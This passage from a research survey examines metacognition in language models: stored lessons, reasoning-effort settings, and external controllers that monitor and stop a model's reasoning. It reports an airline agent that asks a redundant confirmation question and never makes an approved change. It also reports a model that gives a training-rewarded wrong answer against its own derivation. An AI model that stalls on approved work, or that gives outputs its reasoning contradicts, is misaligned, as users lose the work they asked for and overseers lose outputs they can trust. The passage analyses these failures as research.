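A transcript eventually ends, so adaptation across sessions needs some form of storage. Much of the later work follows Reflexion (Shinn et al., 2023), in which an agent attempts a task, receives feedback on the result, and writes a critique of what went wrong. The harness then puts the critique into the prompt for the next attempt. Since the agent retries the same task, a gain may come from the critique, from the feedback that the first attempt failed, or from the extra attempt.

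Later systems try to store lessons that apply more widely. In September 2025, Didolkar and colleagues proposed a "behavior handbook", in which a model turns recurring steps from its earlier solutions into short named instructions for use on new problems. *OmniReflect* (2025) also collects rules from experience, and either the agent or a separate advisor can supply them. If an advisor's rules help just as much, the benefit comes from good advice and doesn't depend on the agent's self-assessment.

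*Meta-TTL* (2026) gives a detailed example of how such a lesson forms. A customer told an airline agent to go ahead and switch flights. The agent asked for confirmation anyway, the customer said yes and ended the conversation, and the agent never made the change. A reviewer model, which reads the agent's sessions, traced the failure to the redundant question. The existing guidance didn't cover this case, so the reviewer added a rule to act at once when a customer has clearly approved a permitted change. In the next session, the agent made the change immediately. The reviewer kept the rule after checking that the agent had followed it and that the failed test now passed.

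That check covers more than most self-correction loops do because it tests whether the lesson affected later behavior. But the agent might have made the change on a second try without the rule. Several runs with and without the rule would show whether it made a difference. The reviewer and the harness also did the monitoring, evaluation and adaptation, while the agent only followed the new guidance.

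A stored lesson can also become wrong. *EvoBelief* (2026) has an agent test its rules as it plays and discard those that fail. In one game, an experiment supported the rule that a door opens when the player holds the blue key. Later in the same episode, the rule failed because it did not include whether the door was locked, and the agent dropped it within three decisions. In the next episode, the agent found a better rule that included the lock.

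The timing of the gains suggests that the rules were responsible. After an unannounced change in one environment, the agent at first did no better than a comparison agent that relied on its prior assumptions. Its advantage was largest in later episodes, after it had adopted a new rule. *EvoBelief* also includes a "shadow" version that learns and tests rules but never acts on the resulting plans. Comparing it with the full system separates the benefit of using the rules from any side effect of collecting them. A no-reflection control for agent memory would work similarly, storing the raw record of past attempts without the lessons drawn from it.

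Because a saved note may have no effect on the network, *MetaAct* (2026) proposes turning feedback into a program that blocks certain actions. In the pencil problem, such a program could reject 43.75. Developers can replay old sessions to see which actions the program would have blocked. But the more of the lesson the program enforces, the less developers can tell from the result whether the model has adapted.

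### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, a test by the ARC Prize Foundation, gives a system unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to learn how each game works by playing. Leading models scored below 1 percent when the test came out in March 2026. Later gains could come from a better model or a better harness, because the harness controls how much of the earlier play the model can see and in what form.

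Running one model with two harnesses would help separate these explanations. If the model scored higher when the harness kept a fuller record of the game, that would mean the network could draw the right conclusions but depended on the software to keep the evidence available. A score for the model alone would be hard to define, because every harness involves some choice about what to keep.

A model could score high without regulating itself, by learning the rules of each game from the effects of its moves, as the models in the reversal task inferred a hidden rule from one error. To test whether self-evaluation contributed, researchers could keep the moves and their effects in the record but remove the model's comments on its own mistakes.

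## Deployed systems and controllers built around models

In a commercial product, the user, the model and the surrounding software all affect how long the model reasons before it answers. Developers divide this control differently, so the model itself performs more of the self-control in some products than in others.

### Who decides how long to think

Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, a guide for programmers who build on Claude models, calls the chain of thought "thinking" and describes it as adaptive. The programmer picks one of five effort levels, from low to max, and the default for Claude Opus 5.5 is medium. For each request, Claude then determines whether to think and for how long. Even the highest level doesn't guarantee any thinking. The only hard limit is a cap on total output tokens, which the software enforces.

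Anthropic's software writes the effort level into the prompt, so the network processes it like any other instruction. A sentence such as "Please think hard before responding" can also change how much Claude thinks. But asking Claude Haiku 5.5 to answer without deliberating doesn't reliably reduce its thinking.

OpenAI divides the decision similarly. Its guide to reasoning models lists up to seven effort levels and says the models use fewer tokens on simpler tasks at any level. GPT-6.2 Astra, which the guide recommends for most reasoning work, does not support the setting "none", but the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra does. A separate "pro" mode, which the programmer has to request, uses more computation on an answer at any effort level.

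Google Cloud offers a "thinking level" setting for Gemini 3 and later models. By default, the level is high and Gemini 3 models vary how much they think. *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) describes the setting as a control on the maximum depth of thinking, so the programmer sets a limit and the model thinks as much as needed within it. According to Google Cloud, programmers can't turn thinking off on Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro.

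These settings let the models decide more about how much to think than earlier products did. Programmers could cap the number of thinking tokens for Gemini 2.5, and from Claude Opus 4.6 on, Anthropic recommended effort levels instead of such budgets. The AWS guide *Adaptive thinking* claims that adaptive thinking reliably performs better than a fixed budget. An adaptive model might do better simply by thinking more, so showing that Claude allocates its thinking well would require comparing the two methods at the same average number of tokens.

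A model choosing whether to think hasn't yet produced anything to monitor, and a classifier that saw only the question could make the same choice, so the choice isn't necessarily self-monitoring. Stopping partway through a chain of thought is closer to self-control, since the model can use what it has written so far. Anthropic notes that Claude tends to think less per request as a conversation gets longer. Earlier thinking may have made later thinking unnecessary, or the length of the conversation may itself have an effect.

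*Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) proposes testing whether a system adjusts its computation to its own estimate of difficulty. Programmers could try this with Claude, because the software reports the number of thinking tokens for each response. Longer thinking on harder problems would be only weak evidence of self-evaluation, since harder problems usually take more steps. A better test would compare thinking length between problems the model usually gets wrong and problems it usually gets right, where the solutions are equally long.

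Settings can also affect adaptation. GPT-5.6 models can by default use their reasoning from earlier turns of a conversation, whereas older OpenAI models can use only the reasoning from the current turn. If an older model concludes in its reasoning that it tends to make mistakes in two-digit multiplication, but leaves this out of its visible answer, it can't use that conclusion in the next turn.

A router is a component, separate from the answering model, that decides which model handles a message. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send each message to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The router chose before either model attempted an answer, so it could predict difficulty but couldn't respond to problems that arose during the attempt.

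### Failures that developers noticed

Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, describing how they tested it and any problems they noticed, which can include failures that no test was designed to find. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), Anthropic describes "answer thrashing", in which the model switches back and forth between two answers. In one example from training, Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that the area of a triangle was 24 and then wrote 48. It wrote, "I keep writing 48 by accident." In its final response, it derived 24 again but gave 48 as the answer.

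Anthropic often saw this on problems where the answer key used in training was wrong. Here, training had rewarded the answer 48. Researchers traced the final answer to an internal feature that promoted "48" and was already active while the model read the problem. A second tool, which translates activations into words, described 48 as the "standard answer". Both findings suggest the model had memorized the wrong number.

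In this example, the model's written evaluation was correct but did not control its answer. *Metacognition in LLMs*, the survey by Liu and colleagues, lists a similar mismatch between reasoning and answer among the metacognitive failures behind hallucinations. But the model could have made the remark about writing 48 by accident without access to its internal states, because both numbers were already in the text. Each new 48 may also have made the next one more likely. Training had rewarded 48, so the model was producing the answer it had learned to produce, and better control would have lowered its reward.

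The example therefore shows that a frontier model's self-evaluation doesn't always control its output, but it is poor evidence of how often this happens in normal use. Anthropic chose the transcript as an illustration, cut parts of it, and didn't see such distressed behavior in ordinary pilot use. Rerunning the training with a corrected answer key would show how much of the behavior came from the errors in the key.

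Opus 4.6 also had trouble stopping. In some programming tests it kept changing solutions that already worked and introduced bugs late in the process. The model may not have recognized that its solution was good enough, or it may have recognized this and continued anyway. A harness that saved the best version so far would have prevented the damage in either case. Anthropic also received feedback in an internal survey of 16 staff members that the model struggled to revise its work when given new information.

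OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over six months of daily use, people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully and that would have taken a person four to eight hours. An automated classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain.

That figure covers only successful tasks. If agents succeeded on, hypothetically, 60 percent of all such tasks, they succeeded without help on fewer than 30 percent. An intervention doesn't necessarily mean that the agent missed an error, because the researcher may have changed the goal, added information or stepped in too early. OpenAI's researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, and there was no comparison group in which they couldn't intervene. The figure shows that agents often succeed with human steering, but not which of the four functions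 the people supplied.

### Checks that the harness schedules

Chain-of-Verification (Dhuliawala et al., 2023) moved part of self-correction into the harness. The model drafts an answer, writes questions that would check its facts, answers them and revises the draft. In some versions, the harness hides the draft while the model answers the questions. For the pencil problem, this means asking for 17 × 24 in a fresh prompt that doesn't contain the mistaken 398. The harness controls when the model checks its draft and what it sees, but the model still does the evaluation. The method reduced false statements in factual answers.

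CRITIC (Gou et al., 2023) gives the model outside evidence, such as search results or a program's output, and has it use that evidence to criticize and revise its answer. This improved results in question answering and mathematics, but the gains can't be credited to the model's judgment alone because much of the evaluation comes from the external tools. CRITIC also uses several model calls per answer, so comparing it with a single attempt doesn't control for the amount of computation.

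In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) left more of the work to the model. They prompted it to work through Ann Brown's cycle of planning, monitoring and evaluation. The model carries out all three phases in its own text, and the prompt fixes only their order. To see how this affected self-correction, volunteers examined answers by Qwen3-8B and counted what happened after an error.

| | Three-phase prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt | Standard prompt |
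|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with an error | 24 | 12 | 20 |
| Model acknowledged a possible error | 15 | 7 | 8 |
| Model identified the error correctly | 14 | 4 | 5 |
| Model attempted a fix | 13 | 7 | 8 |
| Fix improved the answer | 12 | 3 | 1 |

The model corrected its error in 12 of 24 cases with the three-phase prompt, compared with 7 of 43 with all the other prompts combined. Under those other prompts, it attempted 20 fixes but identified only 12 errors correctly, so poor diagnosis may explain many of the failed attempts. The numbers are small, and the difference between the three-phase and chain-of-thought prompts could easily be chance. The rate of unprompted correction under the standard prompt was 1 in 20, but for mathematics problems that prompt asked for only the final number, which left little room for a visible correction.

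Accuracy changed much less. Qwen scored 91.7 percent on school mathematics with both the standard and the three-phase prompt. On CorrectBench, a test of finding and correcting errors, it scored 82.6 percent with the three-phase prompt, the same as with an older reflective prompt, and 82.2 percent with a chain-of-thought prompt. The three-phase prompt lowered the score of Llama-3-8B, which has no reasoning training, from 80.7 to 69.6 percent on school mathematics. It raised Llama's CorrectBench score from 52.9 to 68.1 percent, but the chain-of-thought prompt raised it to 75.0 percent.

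Elenjical and colleagues gave every prompt the same limit of 2,048 tokens, though some prompts may have used more tokens than others. The limit was also too low for hard problems. Qwen scored below 6 percent on AIME problems with every prompt, but it solved most of a different selection of AIME problems in Kang and colleagues' study, where it wrote far longer solutions. So the AIME scores probably reflect which solutions fit within the limit.

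Elenjical and colleagues also built a router. The same model first labels each question "FAST" or "SLOW", and only the "SLOW" questions get the three-phase prompt. Llama scored 57.3 percent on CorrectBench with the router, compared with 68.1 percent when every question got the three-phase prompt. Elenjical and colleagues think the router misclassified short, difficult questions as easy. Sending a random 29 percent of the questions to the three-phase prompt would have given the same score on average.

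One of the router's reported gains can't come from routing alone. On CRUXEval-O, a test of predicting a program's output, Llama scored 5.25 percent with the standard prompt and 5.12 percent with the three-phase prompt. Llama was set to always pick the most likely token, so it should give the same answer whenever it gets the same question and prompt. A perfect router could then score at most 10.37 percent, the sum of the two scores, and only if the two prompts solved entirely different questions. The router's reported score is 11.25 percent, so something else must have changed between the runs.

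### A second model as supervisor

*Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model as the meta-level. Before the first model starts, the second lists the problem's given information, its goal and any constraints. It also rates the difficulty, which determines the strategy and the maximum number of steps.

During the solution, software monitors how often certain words appear. For each chunk of text $C$, it computes

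$$\rho = \frac{N(C)}{|C|}$$

where $N(C)$ counts words from a list and $|C|$ is the number of tokens. One list has words that tend to accompany calculations, such as "let" and "assume", and another has words that accompany a change of direction, such as "wait". If a 200-token chunk contains six words from the second list, $\rho$ is 0.03. When $\rho$ exceeds a threshold, or when too many chunks have passed without a check, the second model looks for errors. If it finds one, it writes advice, and the software inserts this advice into the first model's chain of thought. Once the solution reaches its maximum number of steps, the software inserts a sentence announcing that the thinking is finished, which forces an answer.

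Meta-R1 thus moves monitoring, evaluation and much of control outside the first model. The table shows average accuracy and token count on three sets of mathematics problems for two sizes of a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. DEER, a simpler early-stopping method, asks the model for a trial answer partway through its reasoning and stops if the token probabilities show enough confidence in that answer.

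| Method | 14B: accuracy (%) | 14B: tokens | 32B: accuracy (%) | 32B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controller | 84.0 | 5,691 | 87.4 | 4,588 |
| DEER | 84.9 | 4,690 | 82.9 | 3,556 |
| Meta-R1 | 85.7 | 3,831 | 88.2 | 3,302 |
| Meta-R1 Pro | 87.0 | 3,941 | 89.5 | 3,478 |

The gains are smaller than the paper's summary suggests. According to the summary, token use fell to between 15.7 and 32.7 percent of the original, but the 14-billion-parameter model's use fell *by* 32.7 percent, to about two thirds. The claimed improvement of up to 27.3 percent over other methods matches the relative gain on AIME 2024 from the weakest competitor's 55 percent to Meta-R1's 70 percent, a score that DEER also reached. Much of Meta-R1 Pro's average gain on the 14-billion-parameter model comes from AIME 2024, where the improvement is fewer than two of 30 problems.

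Soft Thinking, which uses no supervisor and changes how the model represents its intermediate reasoning, came close, reaching 89.2 percent with 3,593 tokens on the larger model. Shorter solutions also do not guarantee that total computation is equal or lower, because the second model has to process the problem and every chunk it checks. A fair comparison would include that work.

DEER, which stops reasoning at a confidence threshold, saved 22 percent of the tokens on the larger model but lowered accuracy by 4.5 points. The harness evaluates the reasoning and decides when to stop it, using a signal from the network. If the network is overconfident in an unfinished answer, the harness can stop the reasoning too soon.

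### Learning when to stop

*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) trains a controller instead of setting a threshold. The controller, a separate model with 4 billion parameters, reads the chain of thought at the ends of paragraphs and chooses one of four actions: let the reasoning continue, or ask the reasoning model to be more concise, skip unnecessary steps, or give its final answer. It adds only general instructions, never part of the solution. The controller therefore handles both evaluation and control, while the reasoning model's weights stay fixed.

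The researchers trained the controller by reinforcement learning on several attempts per problem. A wrong answer gets a fixed penalty, however short it is. A right one gets

$$R_i = r_{\text{correct}} + \lambda\,\frac{L_{\max}-L_i}{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}$$

where $r_{\text{correct}}$ is the basic reward for a right answer, $L_i$ the number of tokens the reasoning model wrote, and $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ the shortest and longest lengths among the right attempts. The constant $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus. If the right attempts took 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, they get the whole bonus, half of it and none. Stopping early therefore pays only if the answer is still right.

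On a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the controller raised average accuracy on four sets of mathematics and science problems from 53.3 to 59.0 percent and shortened the output by 47 percent. On a 32-billion-parameter model that it hadn't trained with, it shortened the output by 46 percent while accuracy stayed about the same (62.3 and 62.1 percent). Training for the role seems to have mattered more than size, since the controller outperformed DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general model with 552 billion parameters, by 7.6 points in that role, with slightly shorter output.

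But $L_i$ omits the controller's own computation. Computation can be roughly estimated by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens processed. On MATH-500, the smaller reasoning model wrote 2,857 tokens alone and 1,644 with the controller, a 42 percent reduction. If the controller reads each of those 1,644 tokens once, the estimated computation falls by only about 10 percent, from 7 × 2,857 ≈ 20,000 to 11 × 1,644 ≈ 18,100. For the larger model, the number of tokens falls by 35 percent and the estimated computation by 27 percent. The reduction in time may be greater than the reduction in computation, because a model can read many tokens at once but has to write them one by one.

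### Whose function is it?

Researchers disagree about whether a function performed by the harness belongs to the system or shows that the model lacks it. Upreti and colleagues take the first view. They score an agent's complete run regardless of its internal design, and argue that monitoring a whole run requires a layer above the loop in which the model acts. On this view, an outside controller is the system's meta-level. Dong and colleagues point out that the human brain also has specialized regions for metacognitive control, so having a separate component for it doesn't disqualify a system from counting as metacognitive. Customers also have little reason to care which part of a product catches an error.

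The other view is that the controller compensates for something the model lacks. Dong and colleagues themselves argue that current reasoning models lack a dedicated meta-level, partly because they generate text one token at a time. MIRROR's external router can seem to support this argument, since it enforced limits that the models often ignored.

A model that benefits from an outside controller may still be able to perform the controller's function itself. In *Think²*, the same network corrected more of its errors when prompted to plan and check. If that result holds up, the network could evaluate its work to some extent but often didn't without being prompted. CRITIC's search engine is different because it supplies facts that the model may never have learned, which better self-monitoring couldn't provide.

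Replacing the controller tests more directly whether the function depends on the model's access to itself. Wen and colleagues trained their controller with one reasoning model and then used it with Qwen3-14B, where it raised average accuracy by 2.9 points and halved the output length. Another model could judge when to stop from the text, so that judgment evidently doesn't require access to the reasoning model's activations. The result gives no evidence that Qwen3-14B could make the judgment without the controller.

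The division of labor between a model and its harness can also change. Programmers once set token budgets that current models largely manage themselves, and other functions that need a harness now may later become part of a model through training. It can be hard to tell from outside which of the two performs a function. For example, OpenAI doesn't return its models' raw reasoning, and its pro mode combines all the work behind an answer into one bill. A customer who gets a right answer from pro mode usually can't tell whether the model or the surrounding software caught a mistake, or whether there was no mistake.
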